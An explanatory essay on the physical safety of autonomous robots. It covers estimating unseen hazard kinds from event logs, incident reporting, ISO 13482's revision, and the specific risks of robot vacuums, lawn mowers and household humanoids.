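If one event is picked at random from the log, the probability that its kind is absent from the other 3,999 events is 12 in 4,000, because 12 events in the log are the only one of their kind. The next event to arrive is related to the full log in almost the same way as the picked event is to the other 3,999, so about three of the next 1,000 events should be of a kind that isn't yet in the log. The number of single occurrences could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, so the estimated probability is somewhere around 0.2% to 0.4%.

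The 0.3% must consist of several rarer unknown kinds, because a single trigger with that probability would have turned up about 12 times already. Waiting for each kind to appear is slow. A kind that makes up 1 event in 40,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from the log.

The estimate assumes that events are independent and that future events come from the same mixture as past ones. Three cars that follow each other into one closure should therefore count as one event. A new site, a software update or the first winter changes the mixture, and the maker has to start a new count or argue that the old one still applies. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort events. If they split "crouching" into "tying a shoe", "picking up a box" and "reading a label", more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise, although the robots haven't changed. Reviewers should therefore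 decide beforehand how detailed the categories will be.

The figure also covers only logged events. People whom every sensor missed are counted in neither the 12 nor the 4,000, so a fleet with poor triggers can get a misleadingly low figure.

The rarity of an event also doesn't determine its severity. Suppose familiar kinds of event lead to a serious injury once in 100,000 times, because the maker has already dealt with the worst of them, and new kinds do so once in 100 times. New kinds, at 0.3% of events, then account for about three quarters of the expected injuries. A falling Good–Turing estimate is a sign that the search is making progress, but it can't serve as an acceptance criterion.

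### What operators collect and publish

Waymo's filings from 2025 and 2026 are the closest thing to a public example of how to report such hazards. They give dates, the number of cars involved, the causes Waymo found, the affected software and the remedy. The school-bus filing identifies the software by the dates of the releases that introduced and ended the problem. But the first freeway filing omits how many closures the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can count the failures but can't calculate a failure rate.

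The robot makers in the earlier cases have published much less. The public descriptions of Digit and of NVIDIA's dock cameras contain no miss rates, and in the German trial of cleaning robots nobody systematically tracked software versions. The makers may well collect more than they publish, but there is little public data for a customer comparing two robots or a maker trying to learn from a competitor's accident.

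Part of the reason is who owns the machines. Waymo owns every car in its recalls, so it can restrict the whole fleet without asking a customer, and it put the June software on all its driverless vehicles in two weeks. A robot maker usually sells its machines, and the customer may refuse to send recordings that show its layout, stock and pace of work. In the European Union, the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, allows a manufacturer to use non-personal data from a connected product only under a contract with the user. The customers who agree may also run tidier sites than those who refuse, in which case the recordings will underrepresent the problems at the other sites.

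Privacy is a separate obstacle, because the most important recordings show people. Workers may reasonably fear that a manager will use them to check who was resting, and cameras in private homes make the problem more serious. A maker can blur faces, delete recordings after labelling and keep lidar points instead of images where those are enough. Blurring faces leaves posture and clothing visible, which is mostly what engineers need, but colleagues may still recognise each other, so staff should know what the robot saves and who can look at it.

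Sites also differ too much for the maker to simply pool their events. A trigger that occurs once in 4,000 events across the fleet might occur every day in the one shop where staff kneel to fill low shelves. The maker should therefore look at events by site as well as in total, and record what changed at each site. The user often has that information, since the user moves the racks and hires the temporary staff.

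Incident reporting does little to fill these gaps. American employers must report a work-related death to the federal safety agency OSHA within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24. The duty falls on the employer, so the robot's maker may never hear of the accident, and near misses don't have to be reported. The EU's new machinery rules will require some makers to keep safety records for a year, but these are for the authorities, not for other makers. Until the law requires more, a maker's best option is to require near-miss reporting in its sales and service contracts, with a named person at each site who can send a recording without first showing that somebody was at fault.

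## Household robots: can their surroundings be specified well enough?

Unlike a warehouse or a mine, a home has nobody whose job is to keep the site within the robot's limits, and many homes now have robots. Manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

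### The case that nobody can specify a home

The American standard for industrial mobile robots requires a risk assessment of each site before installation. A two-hour home assessment for every consumer robot sold in 2025 would take 68 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 38,000 people. Household robots therefore arrive in homes that nobody from the maker has seen.

The maker knows equally little about the users. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of rules common to all robots, industrial workplaces exclude or restrict the public, whereas people of any age or ability may use service robots. A babysitter may never have read the manual. A baby lying on a rug is much lower than the child-sized dummies in the German park trial. A dog may attack the robot or sleep in its path.

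A family also changes the layout of its rooms every day by leaving out toys, shopping bags or an ironing board. The owner of a general-purpose robot even chooses its task, so the developer of a household humanoid can't know whether the owner will ask for a cup of tea or for help moving an aquarium, whereas the developer of a warehouse robot knows that it will carry pallets.

An operational design domain also depends on someone noticing when conditions fall outside it. A warehouse supervisor can watch for people in protective suits, but few parents will switch off a household robot because a child has put on a costume.

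Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that older residents, children, pets and clutter are normal conditions in a home, not edge cases. In his view, a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid, so narrowing its domain would remove much of the reason to buy it.

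### Ten factors with five values each

Suppose a developer decides that ten factors matter: the floor, the lighting, the furniture, the nearest person's age, posture and clothing, any pets, the object in the robot's hand, its contents, and the task. With five values for each factor, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At two minutes a run, trying each one once would take 37 years of continuous testing.

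Testers can avoid most of this work by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 in all. One run covers 45 of them. About 50 well-chosen runs can cover them all in less than two hours. These runs find failures that one or two factors cause, such as failing to detect a person in dark clothes in dim light.

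A set of 50 test runs can overlook failures that occur only when three factors combine, such as a person lying down, in dark pyjamas, on a dark rug. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and 50 runs can include at most 6,000 of them. Testing a combination once also gives little information about how likely the detector is to fail. If it misses this person one time in ten, a single run will usually pass.

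More runs can solve both problems, but they can't test a factor that is missing from the list. For example, none of the ten factors describes whether one object is attached to another. Adding this factor with five values would multiply the number of combinations by five, but pairwise testing would need only a few more runs, so the difficulty is in thinking of the factor.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate part of the hazard analysis. Such analysis traditionally starts from a fixed list of functions, but a robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no such list. The ARGOS tool splits an instruction into elements such as "child" and "delivery", looks up each element's physical attributes in a set of rules written by experts, and uses a language model to work out how up to three elements could combine to cause harm. It produced 365 hazardous scenarios from 48 starting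 ones.

In one of these scenarios, a robot carrying hot soup brakes hard to avoid a child, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The tool's solution is to limit braking when the robot carries something hot. But a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second stops in 16 centimetres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and in 64 centimetres if it brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, so with the gentler braking it has to detect the child from almost half a metre farther away.

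Human raters and another language model judged the tool's scenarios better than those from simpler prompts. These ratings are useful evidence about the list's quality, but they don't measure how many real hazards it omits. The experts who write the rules can overlook an attribute, just as a developer can overlook a factor.

### The lamp cord, the cloth and the full cup

In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, examine what such omissions could lead to. They use "open-world safety" to mean that a robot's protections still hold in situations its developers did not anticipate, including when it can't finish its task. The position paper has no new experiments and relies on thought experiments about an imaginary robot called Tony, backed by published results.

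In one example, the owner asks Tony, a household robot, to move a desk lamp. A glass pitcher stands close to the table's edge, and the lamp's cord has looped around its handle. Tony recognises the lamp and the pitcher and plans a path on which its arm touches nothing else. As it lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table.

In another example, Tony wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later the owner asks Tony to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the paint inside isn't visible, and Tony's task record may list the cloth as clean.

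The last concerns stopping. Tony makes the same delivery with an empty container and then with a full one, and each time a person steps into its path. The usual stop works with the empty container but throws water from the full one towards the person. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 22 centimetres in the extra 0.14 seconds.

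Only some of this is a matter of perception.

| Case | What better perception could fix | What it could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp cord | A visible cord that the detector misses, or one that is hidden from the first viewpoint | A specification that never requires a check for connected objects, or a wrong prediction of how the pitcher will move |
| Unwashed cloth | Very little while the cloth is folded | A record that treats an interrupted rinse as a completed one |
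| Full container | Failure to notice that the container is full | A stopping method that suits only empty containers |

Checking only whether the robot detected what was in front of it would therefore catch part of the lamp problem and little else. ISO 21448 also covers specifications and planning algorithms. An analyst who listed "robot throws hot liquid" as a hazardous behaviour would probably find the braking problem. The cloth problem is harder to find because the scene at the chair looks the same whether the cloth is clean or dirty. To include the earlier spill, the analyst would have to start the scenario hours before the robot touches the chair.

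Some experimental evidence supports the concern about context. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that infers safety rules from its camera images. Its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing a boundary, not from violating a correct boundary. Evidence that a component enforces a rule well therefore doesn't show that the rule is right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that engineers must assess whether the whole system conforms to standards under its operating conditions, even if they have evidence for each learned component.

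Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot should treat a doubtful fact as unknown rather than safe. If Tony can't tell where the cord runs, it should look from another side or ask the owner, and it should not use the cloth until it has verified that that particular cloth is clean. They also want tests that keep the request and the visible objects the same and change only the hidden danger, such as the route of the cord. These tests are sensible, but a robot looks for a cord only if it already has information that cords matter, so the proposals help more with known kinds of danger than with kinds nobody has considered.

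### What the revision of ISO 13482 asks of perception

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots that help people outside industry. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is due for replacement. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026.

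The 2024 draft covers service robots for personal and professional use. It excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that fall under certain IEC standards, so it will not cover most household vacuums and mowers. In homes, it matters mainly for assistive robots and humanoids.

The draft covers the sensing of objects and the travel surface in its requirements for safety-related control systems. Developers determine the required performance from the severity of the possible harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. A binding annex covers performance requirements for safety functions. The draft also makes IEC TS 62998-1 a normative reference, which brings in that document's approach to detection capability. ISO 21448 is not among the references. Another clause covers hazards from autonomous decisions and follows ISO 12100's order of priority for reducing risk.

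A footnote requires anyone who uses ISO 13855's data to consider whether the figures suit the robot's users, especially children and older people. This matters because a running child can approach at more than twice the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The 2014 edition's scope includes domestic animals and property where appropriate, while the draft's is described only as "limited primarily to human safety", so the new scope may be narrower and give less weight to a scalded dog or a broken pitcher.

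### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism

In the IEEE Spectrum interview, published in May 2026, Jae-Seong Lee argues that the standard identifies hazards but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for those that arise between a person and a robot. His main point is that the person and the robot change each other's behaviour. Someone who has seen a robot stop a hundred times may begin to walk closer to it. If one in ten people whom the robot misses at first fail to get out of the way, and five in ten fail to after a year of growing trust, the injury rate becomes five times as high even though the detector is as good as before.

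The draft does set some limits, in a binding annex on the performance of safety functions. ISO (2020) also published a technical report with tests for personal care robots, including how far from an obstacle they stop and whether they identify objects correctly. But manufacturers choose which of these tests to run, and ISO warned that the tests had not been widely tried and that few facilities could carry them out. The report has headings for pass/fail criteria in its sections on noise and collision injury, but not in its section on object identification. ISO (2024) provides tests of how well service robots navigate, but expressly excludes using them to validate safety.

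None of these tests measures how people change their behaviour around a robot, so Lee is right about the hazard he cares about most. Researchers could test for it by placing a robot with families for several weeks and comparing how closely people pass it at the beginning and at the end. This would give developers a better estimate of how often people get out of the way. Enforcement is up to regulators and courts, not a standards committee.

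Lee also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, and points out that older adults are not systematically represented in the working groups, although many care robots are meant for them. The people who write the standard know about unusual users. In Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026), published three months before the interview, working group member Paul Yu describes running children, slow older people and curious people who reach out to touch a robot. But Lee's question is about how many such people a test must include.

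### Four ways around the problem

Makers can respond to the argument that homes are too varied by restricting the robot's task, limiting its mass, speed and force so that a missed detection does little harm, letting it survey each home before it acts, or having a person help it remotely. Each measure reduces how much the maker has to know in advance. If a robot only cleans floors, for instance, perhaps four of the ten factors still matter, and the number of combinations falls from 9.8 million to 625. How well these measures work depends heavily on the robot.

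### Robot vacuums

A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 0.18 joules, one twenty-fifth that of a 100-kilogram cleaning robot at the same speed. If it fails to recognise a crouching child, it bumps the child gently and turns away. The maker doesn't need to know what caused the failure, such as a costume the child was wearing, so the search for unknown triggering conditions, the weakest part of a SOTIF analysis, matters least for a robot like this.

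The robot could still fall down a staircase onto someone, catch the hair of a person asleep on the floor, or stop in a dark hallway where an older resident trips over it. Sensors underneath can detect the stairs by measuring the distance to the floor, without any learned model. The motor can cut out when something jams the brush. Tripping is the hardest to prevent because stopping causes the hazard, but the robot can clean during the day and return to its dock.

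Mapping the home helps the vacuum clean efficiently, and the owner can mark areas on the map for it to avoid. For safety, the map is only a supplement, because it goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chair. Remote help is hardly necessary when the robot can switch itself off and wait for its owner.

Vacuum makers can also collect much more evidence than the makers of small industrial fleets. A million vacuums that each run 200 hours a year accumulate 200 million hours in a year. If no serious injury occurred in those hours, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 67 million hours. The claim is valid only if the maker would hear of such injuries, and owners don't always report them.

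The surroundings of an ordinary robot vacuum can be specified well enough, mainly because so little has to be specified. That would change if the maker added an arm to pick up socks. The arm might also pick up a dropped knife or tablet, and the robot would have to recognise what it was holding.

### Robot lawn mowers

A robot mower is also slow and light, but its blade can still injure a child the mower fails to detect. A blade with a radius of 10 centimetres turning at 2,500 revolutions a minute has a tip speed of 26 metres per second, however slowly the mower drives. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* reports that lawn mowers injure about 10,000 children a year in the United States and that 5% of these injuries result in amputations. These figures cover lawn mowers in general, so they show the harm blades can do but not how often robot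 mowers hurt children. Injury rates have stayed much the same for 40 years despite stricter product requirements, which is a reason not to assume that having a standard solves the problem.

The best available test of how robot mowers respond to small bodies on the ground used hedgehogs. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 mowers with hedgehogs of four weight classes in three positions. Some mowers did not detect the juveniles, and depending on the model, an encounter could injure or kill the animal. The study could not establish how often such encounters happen in gardens or how hedgehogs respond to an approaching mower. The findings may also be relevant to children, since a child's hand in long grass may be no larger than a hedgehog.

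Differences between robot mowers suggest that a mower's design matters more than the description of the garden. Some blades pivot and fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, while fixed blades are always exposed. A maker can also set the blade far inside the housing and have it stop when somebody lifts the mower. A tester can push a model of a toddler's foot or hand under the housing from every side and check whether it reaches the blade. The result doesn't depend on light, clothing or the camera's training images.

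Restricting the task helps too. Hedgehogs are active mostly at night, so a timer that allows mowing only by day protects many of them without the mower having to detect them. Keeping children off the lawn depends on parents, who can forget. Surveying the garden beforehand reveals the pond and the flower beds but not a child who comes out later. A remote helper would be too slow, because a mower moving at 0.5 metres per second covers a metre in two seconds.

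A garden can be specified well enough for a mower if a small hand or foot can't reach the blade. A camera then adds useful protection, especially for wildlife. If a hand can reach the blade, child detection becomes a safety function that has to work in every garden, including in long grass and low sun, and this is hard to prove in private gardens. Such a mower should run only in an enclosed area with nobody inside, which most families can't guarantee.

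### Humanoids and other robots that can't simply stop

Humanoid robots are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional uses in 2025. It reported that most current applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator, and it named safety standards among the obstacles to wider use. According to Lee, manufacturers are now moving from laboratory prototypes to products for real homes.

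Unlike the vacuum and the mower, a humanoid can cause harm by stopping. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy. If it loses power and falls, its centre of mass may drop by 0.7 metres, releasing about 410 joules, nearly 14 times as much. A speed limit does not reduce the energy released by the drop. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* reports that no current standard fully addresses the risks of robots that have to balance, although ISO is working on it. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports that ISO's planned humanoid standards focus on workplaces and public settings, so standards for homes may take longer.

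Other robots have the same problem during tasks they can't safely stop halfway. A robot that helps an older person out of a chair can't let go when its camera fails, and one that carries a pan of hot oil has to put the pan down first. Tsai and colleagues use "safe non-completion" to describe a good outcome, in which the robot gives up the task but keeps protecting people until it is no longer handling anything dangerous. This requires a detector that warns the robot early enough to finish the manoeuvre. Half a second's warning before a collision is too little if putting down the pan takes three seconds.

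A common fallback, stopping the robot when a sensor disconnects, doesn't solve this. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for humanoids controlled by language models, requires a protective stop whenever its depth camera, which is not safety-rated, disconnects. This rule handles a fault, but it has no effect if the connected camera fails to register a person. The benchmark also tracks the robot's position with four fixed ultrasonic beacons, which keeps the robot inside its workspace independently of the language model. Beacons suit a laboratory or a single kitchen, but few owners will install them throughout a house.

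A remote operator can help with slow decisions, for example by seeing the lamp cord and telling the robot to free it before lifting the lamp. But the operator usually looks through the robot's own cameras, so glare and hidden objects affect both, and the robot has to detect that it needs help. Remote help is also too slow for fast events. A person who steps out 1 metre in front of the robot and walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second reaches it in about 0.6 seconds, which is hardly enough time for the operator to react even with no video delay. The robot also needs to be able to respond safely on its own when the connection fails.

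A humanoid can survey a home before it acts and map the stairs, the glass doors and where the furniture usually stands. The survey can't cover later changes, such as the contents of a cup or a cord that someone runs across a table. It is still worthwhile because the maker can use it to decide which homes to refuse, such as one with an open staircase beside the kitchen.

The most useful restriction is on the robot's tasks. Lee's objection applies to restricting the home and its residents, and it has less force against a robot that works in any home but does only a few things. A maker might allow the robot to fold laundry and carry cold, closed containers, and forbid it to handle hot liquids or blades or to lift people. A wheeled base that stays upright without power would remove the danger of the robot falling over, and weak arms would make most missed detections harmless. Developers could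 analyse such a robot task by task, but would have to repeat the analysis whenever a software update added a task.

A machine like that is plausible in most homes, but the humanoids now advertised don't fit the description. The surroundings of a full-size walking robot that accepts any request from its owner while children are around can't yet be specified well enough. Its maker can't list the tasks, make a fall harmless or rely on stopping the robot to make it safe. Such robots belong in homes only with a restricted list of tasks and a trained adult close by, until their makers can show that they end an interrupted task safely with loads and people they haven't encountered before.
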